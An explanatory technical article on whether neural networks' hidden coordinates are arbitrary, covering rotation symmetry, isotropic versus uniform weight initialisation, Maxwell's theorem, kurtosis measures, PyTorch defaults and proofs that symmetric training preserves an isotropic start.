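# Isotropic and axis-aligned weight initialisation, and whether a network's learned coordinates are arbitrary

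## What it means for a hidden basis to be arbitrary

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For each input, every unit in a hidden layer, one between the input and the output, produces a number called its activation. Researchers usually treat a layer's activations as a vector, so a layer with 1,000 units gives a point in a 1,000-dimensional hidden space. Each unit supplies one coordinate of that point, and its coordinate axis is the direction in which only that unit's value changes. Together, the axes make up the standard basis of the space.

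Much of the work on understanding networks begins with these axes. A researcher picks a unit, gathers the inputs that raise its value, and looks for a shared feature, such as a curved edge or a plural noun. This makes sense only if the axes are a better place to look than the infinitely many other directions. If a network could perform equally well with its hidden space in any orientation, its final orientation might be an accident. Since weights begin as random numbers, that accident could originate at the start of training, and it might matter whether those numbers came from a distribution that is the same in all directions.

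Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix, whose entries are the weights. Initialisation draws the starting weights at random, typically from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution or from a uniform one, in which all values within fixed limits are equally likely. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise with each weight, and moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction, in proportion to its gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of data at a time. The final weights often differ greatly from run to run, which Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, attribute to the random start and the complicated shape of the loss.

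Adam, a widely used alternative to gradient descent, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. The step is proportional to the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Adam does this calculation separately for each coordinate, which matters for whether a hidden basis is arbitrary.

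### A two-unit network, rotated

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and nothing between the layers but multiplication:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden vector is $W_1x$, so unit 1 holds twice the first input and unit 2 holds the second input. The output is $W_2W_1x = 6x_1+x_2$.

The matrix that rotates a plane by 45 degrees is

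$$Q=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

It is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^\top Q=I$: its transpose undoes it. Orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths and angles. They include reflections as well as rotations, though "rotation" is the convenient word for both. To rotate the hidden space, multiply the matrix that writes to it by $Q$ and the matrix that reads from it by $Q^\top$:

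$$QW_1=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2Q^\top=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&2\sqrt2\end{pmatrix}$$

The output is now $(2x_1-x_2)+2(2x_1+x_2)$, which is again $6x_1+x_2$. The general reason fits on one line: $W_2Q^\top QW_1=W_2W_1$, for any orthogonal $Q$ whatever.

The two networks give the same output for every input, but their hidden activations differ. For the input (1, 2), which both map to 8, the hidden vector is (2, 2) in the original network and (0, 2.83) in the rotated one, so unit 1 is active in the original and silent in the rotated copy. Unit 1 of the original depends on a single input and would be easy to label, while both units of the rotated copy mix the two inputs.

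In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) start from the fact that in a two-layer linear network, $Q$ can be any invertible matrix, not only a rotation, if its inverse replaces the transpose. They used this freedom to choose a solution that performed a classification task perfectly while its hidden vectors for the items traced the outline of an elephant. A preference for small weights removes most of this freedom. They proved that, among the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, the data determine how similar any two hidden vectors are, so the representation is unique up to an orthogonal transformation. The orientation remains undetermined because rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights. In the example, the squared entries of the two matrices sum to 5 and 10 both before and after the rotation.

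Most hidden layers, however, also apply a nonlinear activation function to each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If we put a ReLU between the two matrices, rotation changes the function. For the input (0, 1), the original hidden vector (0, 1) passes through the ReLU unchanged and the output is 1. The rotated hidden vector is (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71), and the output is 2.

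Swapping the two units, along with their weights, would still leave the network's output unchanged. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for several activation functions, which linear maps applied before the function can be undone by another linear map after it. With no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. A sigmoid (an S-shaped squashing function) permits only reorderings of the units, and ReLU permits reorderings combined with a positive rescaling of each unit. Since rotations don't rescale, the only rotations ReLU permits are reorderings.

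### The residual stream is almost as symmetric

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, contain both kinds of space. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer carries a running vector called the residual stream. Each block multiplies this vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear operation, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream. The nonlinear operation happens in the block's own internal space, and the stream has only linear maps going in and out.

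Suppose the stream holds $Qx$ instead of $x$. If every input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ becomes $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$, the nonlinear operation receives the same numbers as before, because $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx=W_{\text{in}}x$. If every output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ becomes $QW_{\text{out}}$, the block's contribution is already rotated and adds correctly to the rotated stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that $Q$ does not need to be compatible with the nonlinearity, because it cancels before the nonlinearity and is applied again after it. The blocks all add to the same vector, so they must share a single $Q$ with the embedding matrix that starts the stream and the output head that turns the final vector into predictions, as *ARO* (2026) explains.

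Normalisation slightly reduces the symmetry. Before each block, a transformer rescales the stream to a standard size. RMSNorm does this by dividing the vector by its length (up to a constant). Rotations preserve that length, but invertible maps in general do not, so the freedom shrinks from all invertible maps to rotations. RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each coordinate as well, but the next matrix can absorb those scales. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues (2024) showed how to fold that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns a LayerNorm transformer into an RMSNorm one with identical outputs, and proved that the rotation symmetry is then exact. They used this symmetry to rotate the stream onto its directions of greatest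 variation and delete the rest. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 and kept 99% of its performance on tasks for which it had no specific training.

### Three claims behind one word

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, expected from this symmetry that individual coordinates of the stream would be "arbitrary", with no special significance, but they reported that this is false in real transformers. "Arbitrary" can mean at least three things here, so it helps to name them.

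The algebra above establishes the function claim, that rotating the hidden space, along with every matrix that maps into or out of it, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This claim is about the architecture, so training runs are not evidence for or against it.

If a training procedure is repeated with fresh random initial weights each time, the final weights follow a probability distribution, called the trained distribution. The training claim is that rotation leaves this distribution unchanged, so a network and its 45-degree copy are equally likely results.

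The single-model claim is that the axes of one trained network's hidden space look like randomly chosen directions under any measurement.

The function claim does not imply the training claim. If every run began from the same weights and used the same data in the same order, gradient descent would finish in the same orientation each time, no matter how symmetric the architecture was. The function claim also does not imply the single-model claim. The original two-unit network has perfect rotation symmetry, but each of its axes carries exactly one input.

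The training claim therefore needs separate support. The final orientation depends on the distribution of starting weights and on what the optimiser does to them. Under gradient descent, the gradient rotates along with the weights, as Singh (2026) sets out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, so a run that starts from rotated weights follows the same path, rotated. If the starting distribution gives a set of weights and its rotated copy equal probability, the distribution of trained weights should do the same. If the starting distribution distinguishes the axes, this argument leaves open whether the trained distribution does too.

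Adam is different, because squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Suppose the gradient for the two output weights in the example is $(3, 1)$. On the first step Adam has only this gradient to average, so it divides each entry by its own size, and the step is $-\eta(1,1)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the rotated network the gradient is $(\sqrt2,2\sqrt2)$. Both entries are again positive, so the step is also $-\eta(1,1)$. Rotating the original step would instead give $-\eta(0,\sqrt2)$, so after one update the two runs are no longer rotated copies of each other. Singh notes that Adam does keep the runs matched under signed permutations, which only reorder coordinates and flip their signs.

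That leaves room for an intermediate case, in which a feature systematically lies on an axis but which axis it occupies can be pure chance. If a network is trained with Adam from starting weights drawn independently from one distribution symmetric about zero, a feature that ends up on coordinate 17 in one run was just as likely to end up on coordinate 400, and with either sign. But it was not necessarily as likely to end up spread across all the coordinates.

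The training claim bears on a single model only through probability. Any one network has some orientation, and a random orientation may happen to line up with the axes. In two dimensions, a random rotation falls within 5 degrees of an axis-aligned position about one time in nine, but in hundreds of dimensions this practically never happens. A reply in the discussion of Caples and Neuhaus (2024), *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, gives this reason for the absence of special axes in a model trained with SGD. It says that nothing in SGD works against features that lie along the axes, but a random start is exceedingly unlikely to land on them. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for symmetries in the training data, where Gaussian initialisation has no preference on average, but sampling noise in a single draw of limited width breaks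 the symmetry.

The converse does not hold, because a procedure that always ended in the same skewed orientation would produce models whose axes all looked random, even though the training claim would be false.

### Excess kurtosis, and what counts as a privileged basis

Researchers say that a space has a privileged basis when the single-model claim fails because the architecture or the training has made some coordinate directions different from random directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term for a basis that encourages features to align with its directions. ReLU layers are the standard example. Based on the function claim alone, a residual stream should have no such basis.

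Testing for a privileged basis requires some idea of what the coordinates of a random direction look like. Elhage and colleagues start from the usual way to generate a random direction, which is to draw each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then rescale the vector to length 1. This method favours no direction because the joint distribution of the draws stays the same under any rotation. An activation vector is a sum of features, so if a network stores each feature along a random direction, the vector's coordinates should also look like draws from a Gaussian. A feature of length 1 in a stream with 1,280 coordinates would contribute roughly $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or about 1/36, to each coordinate.

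Excess kurtosis measures how far the coordinates of an activation vector depart from a Gaussian distribution. It is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform distribution, and large when a few coordinates are much larger than the others. A vector with 1,000 coordinates of which only one is non-zero has an excess kurtosis of about 995, and a random rotation of that vector brings the value close to 0. A high value is good evidence that the axes are special, but a value near 0 is weaker evidence that they are not, because axis-aligned features would also produce it if their strengths followed a Gaussian.

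### What would follow for reading single coordinates

The claim that learned coordinates have no intrinsic meaning is older than the transformer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) inspected units in the upper layers of image classifiers and found "no distinction" between single units and random combinations of them. They suggested that the space as a whole holds the semantic information. *Network Dissection* (2017) compared two hypotheses. Either interpretable concepts turn up in most directions, so a labelled unit is nothing special, or learning converges on a special basis in which units and concepts line up. One can test this by rotating the axes of a layer and checking whether interpretability drops. Measuring accuracy would not help, because a network that undoes the rotation after that layer classifies every image as before.

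If a network's coordinates are fully arbitrary, methods that read single units recover nothing that a random direction would not, according to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026). Only methods that look for directions or subspaces would remain meaningful. If the axes are privileged, many standard ways of comparing two networks, or a network with a brain, miss any information specific to the axes because they give the same score after any rotation.

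They also separate two senses of "meaningful axes". Axes can converge, meaning that independently trained networks develop units with similar responses, and one can check this without knowing what the responses represent. Axes can also have content, meaning that they line up with something a person recognises, such as grammatical number or sentiment. Axes can have either property without the other. Many units, including many in language models, respond to several unrelated things, but this doesn't settle whether the axes are meaningful, because such a unit could still carry more information about one of those things than a random mixture of all the units would.

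### Where a preferred basis could come from

If we gave up preferred coordinates and kept only the properties that every smooth, reversible change of coordinates preserves, we would keep very little. Near any given point, all that remains of a layer's function is its rank, the number of independent directions it transmits. Over the whole space, some topology also remains, such as whether the inputs that share an output form a line or a closed loop. Sparsity, where each quantity depends on only a few others, helps make a mechanism legible, but it is not preserved. Even the 45-degree rotation removed both zeros from $W_1$. So there is good reason to want a preferred basis, provided that something real picks it out.

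The data might make some coordinates non-arbitrary. Neighbouring pixels in an image and successive words in a text have an order that an arbitrary change of coordinates would scramble. Networks preserve part of this order. A transformer, for example, keeps a separate vector for each token. The data is less likely to single out coordinates within that vector, because the first dense layer already mixes the incoming coordinates. The architecture is more likely to do so wherever an activation function acts on each unit separately. No activation function does this in the residual stream, so the remaining candidates there are the optimiser and the distribution of initial weights.

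The starting distribution could matter in two ways. First, it might distinguish the axes directly, as independent uniform draws do, and training might preserve the difference. Second, the spread of the initial weights gives a natural scale for judging how small a change in the weights is, so one could admit only coordinate systems that remain stable under small changes. This restriction would be useful because some coordinate system makes the layers of any trained network look sparse, but an interpretation based on it is of little use if a tiny change in the weights would require a completely different one. The simpler expectation is that the starting distribution does not matter, because the usual Gaussian start has no preferred direction and training would soon remove any preference introduced by another start.

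## Which starting distributions are isotropic, and which ones are used

That expectation assumes the initial weights are Gaussian, and in many networks they are not. PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, draws a linear layer's weights from a uniform distribution by default. Whether this matters depends first on which starting distributions are the same in all directions and how far the others depart from that.

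A random vector $x$ is isotropic if $Qx$ has the same probability distribution as $x$ for every orthogonal matrix $Q$. Bryc (1995), in *Normal Distribution*, uses an equivalent definition, that the vector's component along any direction has the same distribution as its first coordinate. Bryc also proves that every isotropic vector is a random length multiplied by an independent, uniformly chosen direction. Each distribution of lengths therefore gives one isotropic distribution, and the Gaussian is one example.

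People sometimes use "isotropic" for a weaker property, that the covariance matrix (the table of variances and pairwise covariances) is a multiple of the identity. Any vector with independent, mean-zero coordinates of equal variance $\sigma^2$ has this property, and any rotation $Q$ preserves it, because $Q(\sigma^2I)Q^\top=\sigma^2I$. Independent uniform draws and independent Gaussian draws both have it, so telling them apart requires more than variances and correlations.

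### Rotating one side of a matrix, or both

Rotating the output space by $Q$ turns a weight matrix $W$ into $QW$, and rotating the input space by $Q$ turns it into $WQ^\top$. A distribution over matrices can be isotropic in only one of these spaces. For example, if each row of $W$ is an independent vector of length 1 in a uniformly random direction, rotating the input space leaves the distribution unchanged, because each row is still a random vector of the same kind. The distribution does change when the output space is rotated, because this mixes the rows, and the mixed rows usually don't have length 1.

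When a matrix maps a space to itself, or links two spaces that have to rotate together, the same rotation acts on both sides and $W$ becomes $QWQ^\top$. Requiring the distribution to stay the same under this change is a weaker condition than isotropy on either side alone. Hirst and Ramgoolam describe a standard example from physics, the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, which consists of random symmetric matrices whose probability density depends only on the sum of their squared entries. Rotating both sides preserves the symmetry of the matrix and the sum, so the distribution stays the same. Rotating only one side would usually produce a matrix that is not symmetric.

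A transformer's initialisation is isotropic in the residual stream if the joint distribution of all the matrices that write to the stream or read from it stays the same under any rotation of the stream. If the matrices are independent of one another, it is enough for each matrix's own distribution to stay the same.

### Maxwell's theorem

Most schemes draw every weight independently, and among these only Gaussian schemes are isotropic. John Herschel gave the argument in 1850, using the example of a ball dropped at a mark on the ground. He argued that the errors must be Gaussian if the probability of a miss depends on its size and not its direction, and if the errors along two perpendicular lines are independent. Ten years later James Clerk Maxwell used the same reasoning to find the distribution of velocities in a gas without working out how the particles collide.

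In two dimensions the proof goes as follows, if we assume a continuous probability density. A quarter turn swaps the two coordinates, up to a sign, so both have the same density $f$. Independence makes the joint density $f(x)f(y)$. Isotropy makes it a function of distance from the origin alone, so

$$f(x)f(y)=F(x^2+y^2)$$

for some function $F$. Setting $y=0$ gives $f(x)=F(x^2)/f(0)$. Now substitute this back for both coordinates, write $s=x^2$ and $t=y^2$, and let $G(s)=F(s)/f(0)^2$. The equation becomes

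$$G(s)\,G(t)=G(s+t).$$

The only continuous functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, so $G(s)=e^{-cs}$ and $f(x)=f(0)e^{-cx^2}$. This is the Gaussian density, with $c$ positive because otherwise the total probability would be infinite. In more dimensions, the same argument applies to each pair of coordinates. Dropping the assumption of a continuous density adds only one case, a vector that is always zero, which can be counted as a Gaussian with zero variance.

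The theorem needs at least two dimensions, because the only "rotation" in one dimension is a change of sign, which leaves any distribution symmetric about zero unchanged. Bryc reports a result of Pólya's that invariance under only two rotations, by 90 and 45 degrees, is enough to make independent coordinates Gaussian. Kac and Bernstein showed that independent coordinates must also be Gaussian if they remain independent after a single 45-degree rotation. So the rotation applied to the two-unit network earlier makes the coordinates of any non-Gaussian independent start dependent. For example, two independent uniform draws give a point in a square. A 45-degree turn makes the square a diamond, where the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other.

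If a weight matrix has independent entries and is isotropic on the output side, each column is an isotropic vector with independent coordinates, so by the theorem every column is Gaussian. The same holds for the rows if the matrix is isotropic on the input side. A designer who wants independent weights and isotropy on even one side must therefore use a Gaussian distribution, and can choose only its variance.

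### Sorting the common schemes

If the weights need not be independent, other starting distributions can be isotropic too. The most common is a random orthogonal matrix, which Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) define in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* as a uniform draw from all orthogonal matrices (the Haar measure), multiplied by a fixed scale. Rotating this matrix on either side leaves its distribution unchanged, so the start is isotropic on both sides.

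The usual way to produce such a matrix starts with a Gaussian one. The source code in Caffe2's *C++ API* documentation fills a matrix with Gaussian draws and factorises it into an orthogonal matrix and an upper triangular one. Rotating the Gaussian matrix rotates the orthogonal factor and leaves the triangular factor unchanged, so the orthogonal factor inherits the isotropy. The factorisation does not determine the signs of the orthogonal factor's columns, and a routine that chooses them by a fixed convention could bias the result. The code corrects for this by multiplying each column by the sign of the matching diagonal entry of the triangular factor.

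Hu and colleagues proved that in deep networks without activation functions, gradient descent converges efficiently from an orthogonal start at a width that does not depend on depth, while a Gaussian start needs a width that grows almost in proportion to depth. Both starts are isotropic, so the orthogonal start's advantage does not come from a preferred basis.

None of the non-Gaussian schemes with independent entries is isotropic. Uniform draws fill a cube, and random signs, which set every weight to plus or minus the same number, occupy only its corners. A truncated normal is a Gaussian without its extreme values, so how far it is from isotropic depends on where the cut-offs fall. In PyTorch, the user gives the cut-offs as weight values, not as multiples of the standard deviation. Cut-offs at ±2 are severe if the standard deviation is 1, but if it is 0.02 they lie 100 standard deviations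 out and the result is practically Gaussian.

Sparse initialisation sets most weights to zero. PyTorch's version draws the rest from a Gaussian, but the matrix still isn't isotropic, because a rotation would make the zeros nonzero.

An all-zero matrix is trivially isotropic, since rotating it gives zero again. A two-layer linear network with both matrices at zero would never learn, because each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor. If only one matrix is zero and the other is random, the initialisation as a whole is isotropic exactly when the random matrix's distribution is.

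The identity matrix stays the same when both sides are rotated together, but not when only one side is. Rotating one side gives $QI=Q$, a different matrix, so the identity is not isotropic on either side. Rotating both sides gives $QIQ^\top=QQ^\top=I$. An identity matrix between two hidden spaces sends coordinate 17 of the first to coordinate 17 of the second, but it also sends every oblique direction of the first to the same oblique direction of the second. It therefore fixes how the bases of the two spaces correspond without favouring any particular basis. The residual stream does the same thing when it carries a vector past a block unchanged.

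In the following table, $n$ is the width of a square matrix, and the last column gives the excess kurtosis of a single entry. The truncated normal is cut at two standard deviations, and each entry of the sparse matrix independently has a one-in-ten chance of being non-zero.

| Starting distribution | Rotation of one side | Same rotation of both sides | Excess kurtosis of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
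| Independent Gaussian | Same | Same | 0 |
| Random orthogonal (Haar) | Same | Same | −6/(n+2) |
| All-zero | Same | Same | Undefined |
| Identity | Changes | Same | Undefined |
| Independent uniform | Changes | Changes | −1.2 |
| Truncated normal | Changes | Changes | −0.63 |
| Random signs | Changes | Changes | −2 |
| Sparse, Gaussian where non-zero | Changes | Changes | 27 |

The name of an initialisation scheme often doesn't show whether it is isotropic. Xavier (or Glorot) and Kaiming (or He) are rules for setting the spread of the weights, and PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* module offers a normal and a uniform version of each. In the Xavier rule, according to PyTorch, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/(\text{fan\_in}+\text{fan\_out})}$ times an optional factor, where the two fans are the numbers of inputs and outputs. So if a paper reports only "Xavier initialisation", readers can't tell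 whether the starting distribution was isotropic.

### How far a uniform start departs from isotropy

Drawing weights independently from a uniform distribution centred on zero makes directions near the diagonals more likely than directions near the axes, so the dist­ribution is not isotropic. Two weights drawn between −1 and 1, for example, give a random point in a square that extends 1 from its centre along the axes but 1.41 towards the corners. The point is about twice as likely to lie within a degree of a diagonal as within a degree of an axis.

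In higher dimensions, kurtosis gives a convenient measure. Take a vector $w$ of independent, mean-zero entries, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and excess kurtosis $k$, and look at its component along a unit vector $u$, which is $\sum_i u_iw_i$. The variance of this component is $\sigma^2\sum_i u_i^2=\sigma^2$, whatever the direction. To go further we need the fourth cumulant, which is the excess kurtosis multiplied by the squared variance. Cumulants, which Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, introduce among the basic tools for analysing wide networks, add up when independent variables do. Multiplying a variable by $u_i$ multiplies its fourth cumulant by $u_i^4$. The result is

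$$\text{excess kurtosis along } u \;=\; k\sum_i u_i^4 .$$

The sum is 1 when $u$ is an axis and falls to $1/n$ when $u$ is a diagonal, with all its coordinates equal in size. For uniform entries, $k=-1.2$, so the excess kurtosis is −1.2 along an axis. Along a diagonal it is −0.6 in 2 dimensions and −0.0012 in 1,000. For a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is about 3/1,000, so the excess kurtosis is about −0.0036.

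In a wide layer, uniformly initialised weights look Gaussian along almost every direction except the few near the axes. Along an axis, their excess kurtosis is −1.2, which about 1,000 weights are enough to detect because the sampling error is then roughly 0.15. Along a diagonal in 1,000 dimensions, it is −0.0012, and distinguishing that from zero would take tens of millions of independent draws. If a direction of a matrix means a choice of unit vector on each side, the sums of the fourth powers of the two vectors' components multiply, so the excess kurtosis along both diagonals of a 1,000-by-1,000 uniform matrix is about minus one millionth.

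An isotropic starting distribution can have non-zero excess kurtosis. In *Feature learning and generalization in deep networks with orthogonal weights*, Day, Kahn and Roberts (2025) give the fourth moments of a random orthogonal matrix. These imply that each entry has an excess kurtosis of −6/(n+2), or −0.5 at a width of 10. The matrix is still isotropic, because the excess kurtosis is the same along every direction. The earlier formula does not apply here because the matrix's entries are not independent.

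Averages of linear and quadratic functions of the weights do not distinguish a uniform start from a Gaussian one with the same mean and variance. Hirst and Ramgoolam compared uniform weight matrices with a Gaussian model of equal variance, using linear and quadratic functions that stay the same when the units are reordered. The Gaussian model predicted the averages of these functions well, which they attribute to the central limit theorem, the result that a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian. The expected values would match without the theorem, because the expectation of a quadratic function depends only on the weights' means, variances and covariances, which are the same in both cases.

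### Why wide networks respond alike to different starts

The kurtosis formula also applies to a unit's input. Each unit in the next layer receives the activation vector $x$ and computes $\sum_i w_ix_i$, which is the length of $x$ times the component of the unit's weight vector along $x$. Over many random starts, this input has an excess kurtosis of $k\sum_i u_i^4$, where $u$ is $x$ rescaled to length 1. If $x$ comes from 1,000 ReLU units that each received a Gaussian input, $\sum_i u_i^4$ is about 6/1,000, so with uniform weights the excess kurtosis is only −0.007.

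*Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) proves a theorem about this kind of averaging in deep networks. Radford Neal had shown in the 1990s that a random network with one hidden layer behaves like a Gaussian process as it grows wider, meaning that its outputs for any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Later proofs for deep networks assumed Gaussian weights. Hanin's proof requires only that the weights be drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero, variance inversely proportional to the width, and finite higher moments, and that the biases (constants added to each unit's input) be Gaussian.

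The proof goes layer by layer. If we fix the activations of one layer, the inputs to the next layer's units are independent sums of many terms, so the central limit theorem makes them nearly Gaussian. When the activations are random, these inputs are dependent, because their variances all depend on the same activations. But each variance is an average over the earlier layer's units and converges to a fixed value as the width grows, so the inputs become independent Gaussians. Most of the proof shows that the units of deeper layers, which are dependent at finite width, are close enough to independent for these averages to converge.

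The weights do not have to be independent either. *Beyond IID weights* (2023) extends the result to sparse and low-rank matrices whose entries are uncorrelated and exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. It also cites an earlier proof for orthogonal weights.

*Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) bounds the distance between the output distribution of a network with non-Gaussian random weights and its Gaussian limit. With Gaussian biases and a smooth, bounded activation function, this distance is at most a constant times the sum of $1/\sqrt{n}$ over the hidden layers, where $n$ is the number of units in a layer. The proof replaces the weights with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance, one layer at a time, and bounds the error at each step. Going from 100 units per layer to 10,000 shrinks the bound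 tenfold, though the constant depends on the depth and the activation function. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) obtains errors of the same order for random networks of a much wider range of architectures, including recurrent and transformer-type ones.

These results describe the network before training, but Golikov and Yang compare whole training runs in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* (2022). They call a parameter matrix-like if both its dimensions grow with the network's width, as a hidden weight matrix's do, and vector-like if only one does. Input matrices are vector-like because the data fix the number of inputs, and output matrices and hidden biases are vector-like too. Their principle is that two random starts train identically in the limit of infinite width if their matrix-like parameters have the same mean and variance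 and their vector-like parameters have the same full distribution. Replacing Gaussian hidden matrices with uniform ones of the same mean and variance therefore makes no difference in this limit. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), which covers adaptive optimisers, also includes a non-Gaussian setting.

By "identical training behaviour", Golikov and Yang mean that both networks compute the same function after any number of SGD steps. This does not determine how their hidden spaces are oriented, so the shape of the starting distribution may still affect a wide network's hidden basis.

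The entries of a uniform matrix have an excess kurtosis of −1.2 at every width, so they do not become Gaussian as the network widens. Only sums over many entries approach a Gaussian. Helias and colleagues describe a regime of wide networks, called lazy learning, in which training changes the distribution of the weights little. In that regime, a uniform start should still be visible in the trained weights because they have hardly moved.

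Day and colleagues give a related warning about random orthogonal matrices. As the width $n$ tends to infinity, the entries become independent Gaussians, yet a matrix of independent Gaussians is not orthogonal. The dependence between individual entries vanishes, but orthogonality is a condition on sums over $n$ entries, in which the small dependences add up.

### Where averaging fails

In a narrow layer, there are too few terms to average. With two units, even the diagonal has half the excess kurtosis of the axes, and with ten units it still has a tenth of it. The small models that researchers build to study a mechanism by hand can therefore behave differently from wide ones.

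Widening a network does not make a layer Gaussian if each unit in that layer sums over only a few inputs. Hanin points out that when the number of network inputs stays fixed, the first hidden layer does not become Gaussian unless its weights and biases are. The deeper layers do become Gaussian, but their covariance still depends on the distribution of the first layer's weights. This is why Giovagnini and colleagues assume that the first layer is Gaussian.

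Token embeddings are the extreme case. A language model represents each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying an embedding matrix by this vector selects a single row without summing any entries, and the residual stream starts as that row. In the kurtosis formula, $u$ is then an axis of the input space, so the sum of fourth powers is 1. If the embedding matrix has independent uniform entries, every token enters the stream as a vector of uniform coordinates, whether the stream has 10 dimensions or 10,000. In Golikov and Yang's terms, an embedding matrix with a fixed vocabulary is vector-like. They allow that an input layer can be insensitive to the shape of the distribution if the inputs are long vectors whose entries look like independent draws from one distribution, but one-hot vectors are about as far from meeting that condition as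 inputs can be.

Golikov and Yang give a small example in which the distribution of a vector-like parameter changes a network's output. The network has one input, one output and $n$ hidden units, and uses the same weights $U_i$ for its input and output layers. The activation function $\phi$ returns its argument if it lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and zero otherwise. For an input of 1, the output is the average of $U_i\,\phi(U_i)$ over the hidden units. If each $U_i$ is randomly 1 or −1, every hidden unit outputs zero, and so does the network. If the weights are Gaussian with the same variance, about 38% of the units are active and the output approaches 0.031 as the width grows. The two networks therefore compute different functions before any training, and the difference doesn't vanish as the width grows.

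### What the software does by default

PyTorch initialises the weights and biases of a linear layer uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *How are layer weights and biases initialized by default?*, the library's code as of version 1.5.0 sets the weights by calling the uniform Kaiming routine with an unusual setting, $a=\sqrt5$. This reduces the usual factor of $\sqrt2$ in the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1/3}$, so the default is not standard Kaiming initialisation, despite the function's name.

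This starting distribution is axis-aligned on both sides of the matrix. In a wide network, averaging reduces the effect of this alignment for the hidden matrices but not for the biases, because each bias directly affects only one coordinate. When a linear layer with default settings writes to a residual stream, its bias adds the same vector for every token, with coordinates drawn from a uniform distribution.

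By contrast, PyTorch's *Embedding* layer defaults to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, according to its documentation, so its rows are isotropic. If the user reserves a row for padding, that row starts at zero, which is also isotropic. A transformer that used only PyTorch's defaults would therefore start with isotropic token vectors in a stream that axis-aligned matrices read from and write to. If the embedding default were uniform instead, width could not compensate for its lack of isotropy.

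Many transformers override these settings. torch_brain, a third-party library that builds on PyTorch, initialises its embeddings from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02 and describes this as the default in most transformer models. That is much narrower than PyTorch's default for embeddings but close to the spread of its default for linear layers. A uniform distribution between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3n}$, which is 0.018 for a layer with 1,024 inputs and almost exactly 0.02 for one with 833. With 833 inputs, replacing PyTorch's uniform linear weights with Gaussian weights of standard deviation 0.02 therefore changes only the shape of the distribution. With 4,096 inputs, the uniform default has a standard deviation of 0.009, so the same replacement also more than doubles the spread. A difference between the trained networks could then come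 from either change.

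## Proofs that training preserves the symmetry of the start

How much of the starting distribution's shape survives in the trained weights depends on the training procedure. A short proof shows that if every update acts the same way on a network and its rotated copy, an isotropic start leads to an isotropic trained distribution. The proof works for any group of transformations, such as rotations or signed permutations. A group is a set of transformations that includes the reverse of each one and the combination of any two.

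Let $w_0$ be the random starting weights and $T$ the map that takes starting weights to final ones. For every transformation $g$ in the group, assume that

- $gw_0$ has the same distribution as $w_0$, and
- training commutes with $g$, so that $T(gw)=gT(w)$ for all weights $w$.

By the second assumption, $gT(w_0)$ equals $T(gw_0)$. By the first, $T(gw_0)$ has the same distribution as $T(w_0)$, because the same map turns identically distributed inputs into identically distributed outputs. Writing $\overset{d}{=}$ for "has the same distribution as", we get

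$$gT(w_0)=T(gw_0)\overset{d}{=}T(w_0).$$

Applying $g$ to the final weights therefore leaves their distribution unchanged. Checking a single update is enough, because a sequence of steps that each commute with $g$ also commutes with $g$.

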